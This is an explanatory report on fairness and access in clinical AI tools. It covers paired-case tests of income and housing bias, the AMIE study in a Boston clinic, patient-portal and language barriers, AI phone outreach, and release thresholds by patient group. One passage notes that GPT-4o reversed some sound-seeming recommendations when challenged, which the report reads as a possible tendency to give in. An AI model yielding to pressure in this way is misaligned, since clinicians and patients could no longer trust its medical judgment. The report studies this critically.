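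Patients should be able to choose what a caregiver sees. AI-Care keeps a log of completed actions that caregivers can review. This is useful for catching a wrong appointment, but the log would be intrusive if it included everything a patient told her doctor. She might want her daughter to check the medicine list without reading her answers about mood or alcohol.

Screening for dementia needs its own consent. A tool that records a patient's answers about chest pain could also analyze her voice for signs of cognitive decline, but she has not agreed to that by answering the questions. If she is healthy and speaks English as an additional language, the UK results suggest she would have a roughly one-in-three chance of a false alarm.

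## Low-income patients: testing whether stated income or housing changes the advice

A prediction model can underestimate a poor patient's needs because her records are sparse or because it was trained to predict the cost of care. Even when her clinical information is complete and correct, an LLM can also give her different advice because the chart mentions that she is poor or homeless. Testers look for this by changing only the social description.

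### The paired-case method

The tester takes a written case, such as a 60-year-old with chest pain, and asks the model a fixed question, such as whether the patient needs a CT scan. The tester then adds a social description and asks again. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds exactly one phrase at a time, for example that the patient is uninsured, and leaves the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings alone. The result is a difference in percentage points:

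difference = average over all cases of (share of runs recommending the scan with the description − share recommending it without)

If a model recommends a scan in nine of ten runs of the neutral case and seven of ten runs of the low-income version, that case contributes −20 points.

As in a wording test, the tester has to run each version several times. If a model recommends a scan 70% of the time whether or not the case mentions income, single runs of the two versions will disagree 42% of the time by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing versions that share a sampling seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.

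The neutral version shows which group's advice has changed. If a model recommends scans for 60% of high-income patients and 50% of low-income patients, the low-income patients may be missing scans they need, or the high-income patients may be getting extra ones. If the rate in the neutral version is also 50%, that would suggest the high-income patients are getting extra scans. But adding any sentence can change a model's answer, so a careful tester also adds an irrelevant one, such as which entrance the patient used, and checks that the advice stays the same.

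The tester should also report gains and losses separately. If a low-income label adds scans in five cases and removes them in five others, the net change is zero, even though five patients may have lost a scan they needed.

### Emergency cases and imaging

The best-known study of this kind, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the study tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency department cases and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were from real patients and half were synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Each case had 32 versions, 31 with a social or demographic identity and one without.

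The models recommended CT or MRI scans significantly more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for low-income and middle-income patients. The researchers compared these answers with physicians' judgments and with the neutral cases. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports their conclusion that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences this large.

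A smaller, earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It used 23 patient identities and 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked about diagnostic testing, the models chose one of four steps, from no further tests to advanced imaging. Only four of the nine models showed any significant difference on this question. In one of them, Qwen-2-72B, a high-income label raised the average answer by 0.22 of a step.

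Recommendations for mental health assessments changed far more, and across the nine models, homeless patients got them about 41% more often. One case described a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhea who appeared weak. Most of the models did not recommend a mental health assessment in the neutral version but did when the patient was homeless or unemployed. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for the recommendation.

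The team ran each version only once and averaged the absolute differences from the neutral case into a bias score. Positive and negative differences can't cancel out, so random variation alone would push the score above zero. That makes the low scores for triage, 0.7% to 2.3%, hard to interpret. The mental health scores had a much wider range, from 2.2% for Gemma-2-9B to 25.0% for Qwen-2-72B. The paper concludes that a model's size and type did not affect bias, but a hospital choosing between those two models would have had good reason to prefer Gemma-2-9B on this measure.

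### Dizziness cases and the opposite result

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 synthetic emergency cases, each with a neutral version and 33 versions that added different social descriptions. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about every version, ten times each, giving 2,040,000 responses.

This time, a low-income label raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.8). Homelessness lowered referrals to mental health care by 7.7 points, and by 9.1 points for patients who were also Black. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Repeating each case ten times makes its result more reliable, but there were only 100 cases, all about one symptom.

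The two studies' imaging results could be partly consistent if high-income patients got the most scans, low-income patients fewer and neutral cases the fewest. But this ordering cannot fully explain the results, because low-income patients got less testing than the neutral cases in the 2024 version.

The choice of symptom may matter more. With dizziness, the doctor's main worry is often a stroke, and a model may associate poverty with untreated high blood pressure or with difficulty returning if symptoms get worse. Either association would favor an immediate scan. The earlier study averaged over many complaints, including back pain, where a scan is often optional and a model may associate scans with patients who can pay. The form of the question also differed. A yes-or-no question about brain imaging forces a decision, whereas a four-step scale lets a model choose an X-ray as a middle option.

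The models also differed. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found that the effects of income and insurance varied with the model and the task. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the same dizziness cases through both sets of models with both forms of the question.

Mental health referrals are also inconsistent. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 100 clinic cases and found that low-income patients had 1.49 times the odds of a mental health recommendation. If the rate for neutral cases were 20%, the rate for low-income patients would be about 27%. Homeless patients also got more of these recommendations, the reverse of the dizziness result. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model's known bias in one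 specialty will run in the same direction in another.

### Real triage records and stigmatizing details

A change in advice does more harm if the patient was about to get worse. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Jarrett and colleagues measured this. They used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source LLMs then chose which patient in each pair to prioritize. Given neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

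The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%.

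Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, but low-income patients may still be affected through other details in their charts. Someone who can't get an appointment elsewhere may use the emergency department often, and her chart will then contain the kind of detail that caused the most harmful shifts. A paired-case test that adds only "low-income" or "uninsured" would miss this, so testers should also add missed appointments, frequent visits and unfilled prescriptions.

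Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the pairs differed in content as well as tone. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with active heroin use that day, which a doctor would want to know about because it affects what could be wrong and which drugs are safe. Another compared an established patient who has several chronic conditions with one who had made 17 visits in a year. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need pairs of phrases that state the same facts.

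The patient's later deterioration shows that the switch was wrong for her, but because the researchers added the details, the outcome data can't show whether real frequent visitors have a different risk from other patients.

### When a difference is bias and when it is good care

If the 78-year-old woman with chest pain lives on $14,000 a year, her doctor should consider whether she can pay for a new drug, because the prescription won't help her if she never fills it. A tool that gave identical advice to rich and poor patients would fail her, so zero difference in advice is not always the right target. But her income does not change whether she needs a test for a heart attack.

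Most cases become clearer if the reviewer separates what the patient needs from how she can get it. Income and housing should mainly affect how she gets it. They can justify a cheaper drug that works as well, a ride to the hospital or a longer stay for someone with nowhere to recover. If she needs a scan she can't afford, the tool should still recommend it, mention the cost and suggest where to find help. She may decline the scan once she knows the risk of going without it, but she can't make that decision if the tool leaves it out.

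One objection is that poverty helps predict health. If low-income patients have more untreated high blood pressure, a model that ignores income will underestimate some of their risks. This matters when no better information is available, but emergency department staff can measure the patient's blood pressure and ask whether she takes her tablets. Once the case includes those facts, income should add much less, and advice that still changes with income needs another explanation. The smaller differences in the clearer dizziness cases fit this reasoning, but they also show that models relied most on social labels in the less clear cases, where a doctor would most want help.

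| Change when the case mentions poverty or homelessness | Good care if | Probably bias if |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper drug | It works as well for this patient | It works less well and the tool never mentions the better one |
| Admission instead of discharge | She has nowhere safe to recover | It persists when the case states that she has a bed and someone to look after her |
| A mental health assessment | She has symptoms, or every patient gets the same screening | Only her housing has changed |
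| More brain imaging | She has a specific risk, or cannot return if she gets worse | It persists when blood pressure and follow-up are the same |
| No scan, although she needs one | She has heard the recommendation and declined | Her income alone removed it |

A reviewer can test these explanations by changing the fact that would justify the difference. Suppose a model recommends a scan in 80% of neutral runs and 70% of low-income runs. The reviewer adds to both versions that insurance will pay for all tests. If the gap nearly disappears, the model was probably reacting to cost. If the gap stays at ten percentage points, the patient's stated income seems to be affecting the model's medical judgment. Either result is a fault when the patient needs the scan. The first suggests instructing the model to judge medical need separately from cost, while the second may require a different model.

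Asking the model for its reasons is a weaker check. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o often justified a mental health assessment by citing the patient's social group, but the bias was implicit in a quarter of the 40 cases examined. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz also found in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) that a model can reach a correct answer through biased reasoning.

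The reviewer also needs a standard for the right answer, because a higher imaging rate for low-income patients with dizziness could mean fewer missed strokes or more unnecessary scans. Two or more clinicians should decide what each case requires before they see the model's advice, and mark which parts of the plan may reasonably change with income or housing. The most useful result is then the number of needed scans, admissions and treatments that the model stops recommending when the patient's income or housing is stated.

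### Prompts that tell a model to ignore social details

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested this on six models that were among the best in late 2025. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each with an affluent and a poor patient. In half of the runs, they told the model to consider the answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the affluent patient and then the poor one, with each figure based on ten runs.

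| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
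| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

Overall, the gap fell from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, and accuracy rose. But a developer should not look at the gap alone, because a model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Grok's diagnostic gap went from 60 points to 10 points in the opposite direction, but its average accuracy halved. Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnostic gap before the instruction because it was always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had diagnosed the poor patient correctly a few times before the instruction, but never did so after it.

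These gaps can't be attributed to income, because the patients also differed in other ways. In the diagnostic case, the affluent patient was a male banker from Texas and the poor one was an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes, so sex, origin, immigration status and appearance all changed along with income. Country of origin can also be medically relevant. An infection that causes seizures is more common in parts of Latin America, although a normal brain scan makes it less likely here. The instruction didn't specify which facts the models should ignore. The results show that a prompt can help, but two cases are too few to show how much it would help across a clinic's patients.

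Another option is to challenge the model after it answers. In the 2024 study, Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 mental health recommendations it had made for a social group but not for the neutral patient. It reversed 20 of the 30 that openly relied on the patient's group and four of the ten with implicit bias, or 60% overall. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases, which matches the share for the openly biased answers alone. The test did not include sound recommendations, so some reversals may reflect a tendency to give in when challenged. Developers should also challenge correct answers and count how many the model abandons.

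Broader safety instructions have been tested in larger studies, but they address a different problem. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%. The overall rate doesn't show whether low-income patients benefited equally. Benkirane and colleagues found that reducing gender bias could introduce ethnic bias, so developers should repeat the whole paired-case test after changing a prompt, including for groups the prompt was not meant to help.

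### Hiding details and adding clinician review

Removing income and housing from the text is more dependable than telling the model to ignore them, because the model then answers the neutral case. This eliminates the difference that stating them made in the paired test. In the dizziness study, hiding homelessness would have removed the 7.7-point fall in mental health referrals. Clues such as an address, a shelter's phone number or a note about missed appointments would remain.

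Hiding all social details can also harm care. If a patient's homelessness is hidden, the tool may prescribe a medicine that needs a refrigerator or recommend rest at home. A sensible compromise is to run the tool in two steps. The first, without social details, produces the diagnosis, urgency and necessary tests. The second adds income and housing to plan how the patient will get that care, and cannot remove anything from the first step's results without a clinician's approval. Some social facts belong in the first step, such as a night spent outdoors in freezing weather, so clinicians should choose what to hide instead of deleting every mention of housing. This design requires one extra model run per patient and still needs a trial.

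Stigmatizing wording in clinical notes needs editing more than deletion. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that such language skews LLMs' decisions, so editing it is worth attempting. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a fine-tuned model that identified it with 97.2% accuracy in intensive-care notes and 97.9% in notes from another health system. If 5% of notes contained such language and the 2.8% error rate applied equally to notes with and without it, about a third of the flags would be false. The software could suggest replacing "noncompliant" with "did not take the tablets because of cost" if the chart supports it. Someone should check that the edit keeps every clinical fact.

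Clinicians who review a model's advice may miss bias against low-income patients because they see one patient at a time. If a model orders scans for 46 of 100 low-income patients instead of 50, each of the four missing scans may look like a reasonable judgment. Doctors' review also did little to correct the cost-based risk score. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the bias if the software ran each case several times with and without the social details and showed both recommendations when they consistently differed. Ten runs of each version would mean 20 runs per patient. That is little computation for a decision about admission, but it may take too long when someone has chest pain. In that situation, the tool should alert staff first and make the comparison afterwards.

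## Who can reach the tool: devices, portals, study rules and clinic resources

The 78-year-old woman with chest pain has no laptop and has never opened her clinic's patient portal, the website where patients read their records and message staff. If the clinic offers a diagnostic tool only through that portal, the tool can't help her, even if its Vietnamese is good and its advice is fair. AMIE's study in a Boston clinic provides the most detailed evidence on which patients get as far as a conversation with a diagnostic tool.

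### The AMIE study in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues ran the study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. People with an urgent care appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received a transcript and a summary. Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

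The final diagnosis came first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 55 of 98 patients (56%), in the top three for 73 (75%) and in the top seven for 88 (90%). Physicians who did not know which work was AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective, which matters to patients who pay for their own tests. AMIE could not examine patients or read their records, which probably led it to keep more possibilities open. The comparison also favored the clinicians because they had received AMIE's transcript.

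Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. The first version of the paper lists three cases in which they spoke up: one checked a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation had not yet happened. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that in the *Lancet* version, physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

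None of the 100 conversations had a safety stop, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 8% among the roughly 38 participants known to be 50 or older.

### From 1,452 visits to 100 conversations

The study required patients to have an active portal account, English as their recorded primary language and a device other than a cell phone. They also had to be established patients with a single complaint that staff had judged not to be an emergency. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

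| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
| Patients who signed the consent form and started | 114 |
| Patients who completed the conversation | 100 |
| Patients who also attended their appointment | 98 |

The number of patients fell from 1,452 to 140 because the rules excluded some, others declined or did not respond, and recruitment ended once 100 people had finished. The drop therefore does not mean that 90% of patients were unable to use AMIE. Recruitment was slow enough that the team doubled the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through.

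Later losses are easier to interpret. Twenty people who had agreed by phone never completed the online consent form, and six completed it but missed the session. Some of the 20 might have stayed if a staff member had read the form aloud to them. Of the 114 who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's procedures, five because the system failed, and two because their real concern was one the study excluded.

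Brodeur and colleagues report that device problems stopped roughly 7% of patients. Many others needed help before AMIE's first question, because they had to log in with a special username and password, allow microphone access and share their screen. The researchers say the true barrier is probably larger, because recruitment "deliberately screened out those without an adequate device".

The participants were also younger than the clinic's patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits. The shares of women and White patients were close to the clinic's. Supervisors noticed that conversations with older patients often ran long, partly because these patients typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe.

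English was the home language of 86% of participants. Eight of the 98 skipped the survey, so at most six reported another language. The survey covered health literacy and experience with technology but not income. AMIE's 90% accuracy was therefore measured in a fairly young, English-speaking group with computers, and there is no basis for assuming it applies to the woman with chest pain.

### Why a first safety study has such rules

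The device rule was for safety, because each patient had to join a video call and share a computer screen so that the supervising physician could read the conversation as it happened. The team used the portal to send study information securely. The hospital's ethics board required the study to exclude pregnant patients, and nobody had yet tested AMIE on mental health complaints.

The language rule probably helped keep patients safe too, since a supervisor has to understand a message immediately to act on it. Including Vietnamese-speaking patients would have required a bilingual physician on every call, or translation software, which could make mistakes.

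These are good reasons for the first 100 conversations. But people with memory loss or limited English face more risk from a conversational tool than the patients in Boston did, and if every study leaves them out, they will first use it after release, with less supervision. In a second stage, a physician could sit beside the patient at a clinic computer, so nobody would need a laptop, a portal account or a shared screen. A bilingual physician could supervise all the sessions in one language on the same day.

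Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced Google's next study, a trial with Included Health, a company that provides care online. Random assignment should show whether AI improves on usual care, which the Boston study could not show because it had no comparison group. But if the trial recruits people who already see doctors online, it will again miss those who can't. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in Google's summary of the Boston results, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, say that the effects of health literacy, technology skills and familiarity with chatbots still need research.

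AMIE's video version would spare patients the typing, which could make it accessible to some older patients. But it would also require a camera, a steady connection and a room where nobody can overhear, which could exclude some low-income patients. So far it has held consultations only in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

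### Portals, internet access and private space

In 2024, 77% of US adults said a provider or insurer had offered them online access to their records, and 65% had used it in the past year, according to the federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC. A tool available only through a portal would therefore not initially reach about a third of adults. Among portal users, 57% had used an app and 42% only a website. A tool that doesn't work on a phone therefore doesn't fit how most portal users now get access, although many app users also own computers.

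Portal use is lower among older patients and those who prefer a language other than English. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient portal use by demographics* describes a study of 250,345 patients aged 50 and over with chronic conditions at M Health Fairview, a Minneapolis health system. Only 42% of those aged 65 and over had ever logged in. By preferred language, the shares were 38% for Hmong speakers, 28% for Spanish speakers and 21% for Somali speakers. Because these patients had chronic conditions and often a decade or more to log in, a lack of reasons to use the portal can't explain the low figures.

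Part of the gap comes from who is offered a portal. *Patient Factors Associated With the Use of Online Portal Health Information*, based on a 2022 national survey, found that providers and insurers more often offered portals to insured people, college graduates, households earning $50,000 or more and people satisfied with their home internet. *Barriers to Patient Portal Adoption Among a Bilingual Patient Population* cites similar findings for people with limited English, who received far fewer offers but were more likely to download their health information and send it on.

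Encouragement from providers may increase portal use. In the federal survey, 87% of people whose provider encouraged them to use the portal did so, compared with 57% of those who were offered access without encouragement. Staff may encourage the patients they expect to log in anyway, so the real effect is probably smaller than 30 percentage points. Encouragement is still cheap, and a clinic could try it first with patients it has never invited to use the portal.

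An invitation is of little use to a patient who can't read the login page. In late 2024, Chen, Watanabe and colleagues checked the portals of 511 hospitals in counties with many residents who speak limited English (*Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US*, 2025).

| Languages of the login page | Hospitals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 150 | 29.4% |
| English and Spanish only | 305 | 59.7% |
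| English, Spanish and at least one more | 56 | 10.9% |

Only 24 hospitals (4.7%) had a login page in their county's most common language after English and Spanish. The paper lists ten additional languages found across all the portals. Vietnamese is not among them, although it is one of the three most common languages of people with limited English. Hospitals in counties with more residents with limited English were no more likely to offer a second language. The check covered only the login page, so some patients who log in on a Spanish page may then find the portal itself in English.

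Some patients with cognitive decline have a caregiver who can use the portal for them, and caregiver access is becoming more common. In 2024, 51% of caregivers had used the portal of the person they cared for, up from 24% in 2020.

Portal figures also don't measure where a patient would hold the conversation. Someone with a prepaid phone may run out of data halfway through, and someone who shares a room may not want to answer questions aloud about alcohol or violence. A tool can reduce both problems by saving each answer as it arrives, letting patients switch between speech and text, and telling them at the start which topics will come up. A clinic can also offer them a quiet room.

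### Multiplying reach, completion and accuracy

The share of a group that gets a correct answer from a tool depends on three things:

share helped = share who start × share of those who finish × share of those with a correct result

Here are two invented groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start a conversation | 90% | 50% |
| Finish it | 90% | 70% |
| Get a correct result | 90% | 85% |
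| **Share helped** | **73%** | **30%** |

A developer who published only accuracy would show a gap of five percentage points, but the gap in the share of people helped is 43 points. Raising the second group's accuracy to 90% would increase the share helped only from 30% to about 32%. Raising completion to 90% instead would increase it to 38%, and raising the share who start to 90% would increase it to 54%.

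That last figure is optimistic, because the people who join once access improves are likely to find the tool harder to use. If half of these newcomers finish and 80% of those who finish get a correct result, the share of people helped would be 46%. Overall accuracy would fall from 85% to about 83% even though more people benefit, so a developer whose only target is accuracy has a reason to keep access narrow.

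The invented completion rates are not extreme. In Boston, 88% of those who started finished, but in the earlier test of a dementia interview only 19 of the 30 patients (63%) did. A clinic should count all of its patients who could have benefited, including those it never invited, and record the step at which each one dropped out. A correct result is also only a rough measure of benefit, since some of these patients would have received the right diagnosis from their doctor anyway.

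### Telephone calls at WellSpan

A phone call requires no portal, app or typing. In *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, Bhimani, Baker and colleagues studied calls an AI agent made over nine days in September 2024 for WellSpan Health, which serves parts of Pennsylvania and Maryland. All 1,878 patients were due for colorectal cancer screening and had no active online profile with WellSpan. The agent explained the screening in English or Spanish and offered to send an at-home stool test kit.

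| | Spanish speakers (517) | English speakers (1,361) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that connected | 69.6% | 53.0% |
| Average length of call | 6.05 minutes | 4.03 minutes |
| Patients who requested a kit | 94 (18.2%) | 97 (7.1%) |

Spanish speakers were about 2.6 times as likely as English speakers to request a kit, only partly because they answered the phone more often. Of those the agent reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers requested one.

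The study shows that an AI caller can reach many people whom a portal would miss, and that Spanish speakers need not do worse. It can't show that AI was the cause, because WellSpan did not randomly assign patients to the AI agent, a human caller or a letter. A bilingual staff member might have done as well or better. English and Spanish speakers may also have lacked online profiles for different reasons. Some English speakers may have been avoiding contact with the health system, while some Spanish speakers may never have received an invitation they could read.

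After Bhimani and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, state and call length, Spanish speakers still had twice the odds of requesting a kit. Adjusting for call length is questionable because patients who say yes stay on the line to arrange delivery. The statistical model also fitted the data poorly by the paper's own test. More importantly, the researchers did not record how many people used the kit. If half of those who requested a kit used it, the calls would have led to a completed test for about 9% of the Spanish speakers and 4% of the English speakers.

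Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, paid for the study and employed nine of the 12 authors. Two others received payment for their work on the study, and the last worked for WellSpan. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but a health system considering a purchase should want an independent randomized comparison that measures completed tests.

### Choosing a route

Offering a kit by phone is much simpler than asking about chest pain. A diagnostic interview would depend far more on speech recognition, which makes more errors for many of the patients a call is meant to reach.

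| Route | What the patient needs | Who may still miss out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | Any phone, and enough hearing to follow a call | People who don't answer unknown numbers, or whose speech the software transcribes badly | The WellSpan study |
| Text messages | A cell phone and the ability to read and type | People with limited literacy, poor eyesight or memory loss | More colorectal screening when combined with bilingual navigators and home tests |
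| Tablet or kiosk in the clinic | A visit to the clinic | People who can't travel or take time off work | More cancer screening with educational videos and touchscreens |
| Community health worker with a device | A visit or a meeting place | People in areas with too few workers, or who don't want a neighbor to know | 35% better attendance for preventive exams in an earlier program without AI |

The evidence for the last three rows comes from prevention research that Bhimani and colleagues cite. None of that research tested a conversational diagnostic tool, and no study here compares the four routes in the same patients.

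For low-income patients with a new symptom, the phone is probably the best place to start because it has the fewest requirements. The clinic should call from a number that patients recognize and have a staff member ready to take over. For patients with memory loss, a community health worker or a supervised tablet is likely to be safer, since someone in the room can see if the patient is confused or short of breath. The worker should help with the device but not answer for the patient.

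A clinic can combine routes at little extra cost by starting with the one the patient prefers and switching to another after two failed attempts. It should save the answers centrally, so that someone who gives up on the text messages doesn't have to start again by phone.

### What clinics can afford to run and check

Few clinics serving poor patients could match the Boston clinic's resources. A coordinator looked for eligible patients every day, seven physicians took turns watching the conversations, and Google supplied the system. If each session took 45 minutes of a physician's time, supervising 100 sessions would take 75 hours. Supervising 100 in each of three languages would take 225 hours from bilingual physicians.

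Even there, clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and send it by email. In a clinic with fewer staff, the first mention of a serious symptom could be in a summary that no one has read.

Direct evidence on which clinics can buy and test AI is scarce, but their use of simpler technology gives some indication. TechTarget describes a study of patients' online messages in which people covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, were 4.9 percentage points less likely to get a reply within a day than those with commercial insurance. The researchers blamed a lack of staff and procedures at the clinics these patients tend to use. TechTarget also reports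 federal findings that small, rural and independent hospitals, and those with smaller record-system vendors, less often let patients view, download and send their records. A hospital that struggles to offer this is unlikely to have staff free to test an AI tool in a language such as Vietnamese.

A hospital's portal vendor can affect language access as much as the hospital's intentions do. Chen, Watanabe and colleagues found a login page in at least two languages at 77.5% of hospitals with Epic's portal and 85.9% of those with Cerner's, but at only 53.2% of those with other vendors. Low-budget clinics that buy cheaper systems may therefore get less language support, and an AI tool built into such a system would have the same gap.

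Clinics can share much of the cost. Ten clinics with 15 Vietnamese-speaking volunteers each could together run a test that none could run alone, using one set of cases and one team of bilingual reviewers. A regional network could also run one phone line for all of them. Each clinic would still have to check that summaries arrive and that someone reads them, because that depends on its own staff.

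### Free chatbots for people without a doctor

General chatbots avoid most of these obstacles. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one at any hour, in many languages, without insurance, a portal or an appointment. People who are afraid of a bill, or ashamed to ask a doctor a basic question, can ask a chatbot instead. For someone who would otherwise wait and hope to get better, advice that is right most of the time may be an improvement.

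Critics answer that using a chatbot doesn't give people access to care. It can't listen to a patient's chest, order a blood test or prescribe a drug, and someone without a doctor may have nowhere to take its advice. People also get much less out of chatbots than the models' own scores suggest, as participants did in the Oxford experiment with medical scenarios. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which chatbots outside the health system underestimated how urgently people needed care. According to Hits Radio, the AMIE researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

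Sharing medical records with AI can also expose people to new privacy risks, law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026). HIPAA mainly binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover conversations with a consumer chatbot. Patients who fear immigration enforcement or losing a job have the most reason to care about this, and they may also have no other source of advice.

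Free chatbots do not remove every access gap either. Among the Boston participants, 37% used a chatbot several times a week, while 38% used one less than once a month or never. Only 24% had used one for their own health. All the participants had a computer and a primary care practice, so these percentages don't represent low-income people without a doctor. High use in that group would show that people want advice, but it wouldn't show that the advice helped them.

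The disagreement depends largely on what help patients would have without the chatbot. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who have no doctor and need care today, 50 would seek it unprompted. If a chatbot persuades 20 of the others to go but wrongly reassures five who would have gone, 65 get care instead of 50, although those five are worse off. If the same people could call a nurse whose advice gets 85 of them to care, replacing the nurse with the chatbot would leave 20 more without care. A free chatbot can therefore be worth recommending where there is nothing else and still be a poor reason to close a nurse line.

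Researchers could measure this by recruiting people without a regular doctor, by phone and in person as well as online, and randomly assigning them to a chatbot, a nurse line or whatever they would normally do. They should track whether those who needed care got it in time, as well as the bills for unnecessary emergency visits. Until there are results, community clinics can give people a short printed list, in their own language, of symptoms that need an ambulance even if a chatbot advises otherwise. Chest pain should be at the top, along with a phone number that a nurse will answer.

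## Deciding on release and monitoring results by patient group

Before a clinic sees a diagnostic tool's test results, it should write down which patients may use the tool and what would make the clinic withdraw it, because a team that has spent a year on a tool can usually find a reason to accept 82% as close enough to 90%. Ekstrom recommends that hospitals register their evaluation plans for ambient scribes before rollout, and the same advice applies to any clinical AI.

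The clinic names the patient groups, chooses the harm that matters most for each and sets a limit on it. It then tests the tool, releases it in stages and monitors the results. If a harm exceeds its limit, the clinic restricts the tool or stops using it.

### Groups, harms and limits

Here is an invented plan for a tool that interviews patients about new symptoms:

| Group | Harm to prevent first | Limit | If the tool exceeds it |
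|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese speakers with limited English | An urgent symptom is missing from the summary | 3 serious errors in 100 interviews | An interpreter joins from the start |
| Patients with cognitive decline | A false answer about medicines or timing reaches the clinician unchecked | 3 serious errors in 100 interviews | A staff member conducts the interview |
| Low-income patients | The tool drops a needed test when the chart mentions income or housing | No dropped tests in 300 paired cases | The clinic hides social details from the diagnostic step or changes the model |

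Setting the limits takes judgment, and the best guide is the care patients get now. If interviews through an interpreter already miss an urgent symptom 2% of the time, a limit of zero would rule out a tool that misses fewer. The clinic should therefore measure its current interviews the same way it measures the tool before it sets the limits.

The 78-year-old woman with chest pain belongs in all three rows. No clinic will find enough patients like her to test them as a separate group, so a clinician should check every interview with a patient like her.

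### How many patients a test needs

The number of ill patients needed to estimate sensitivity is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

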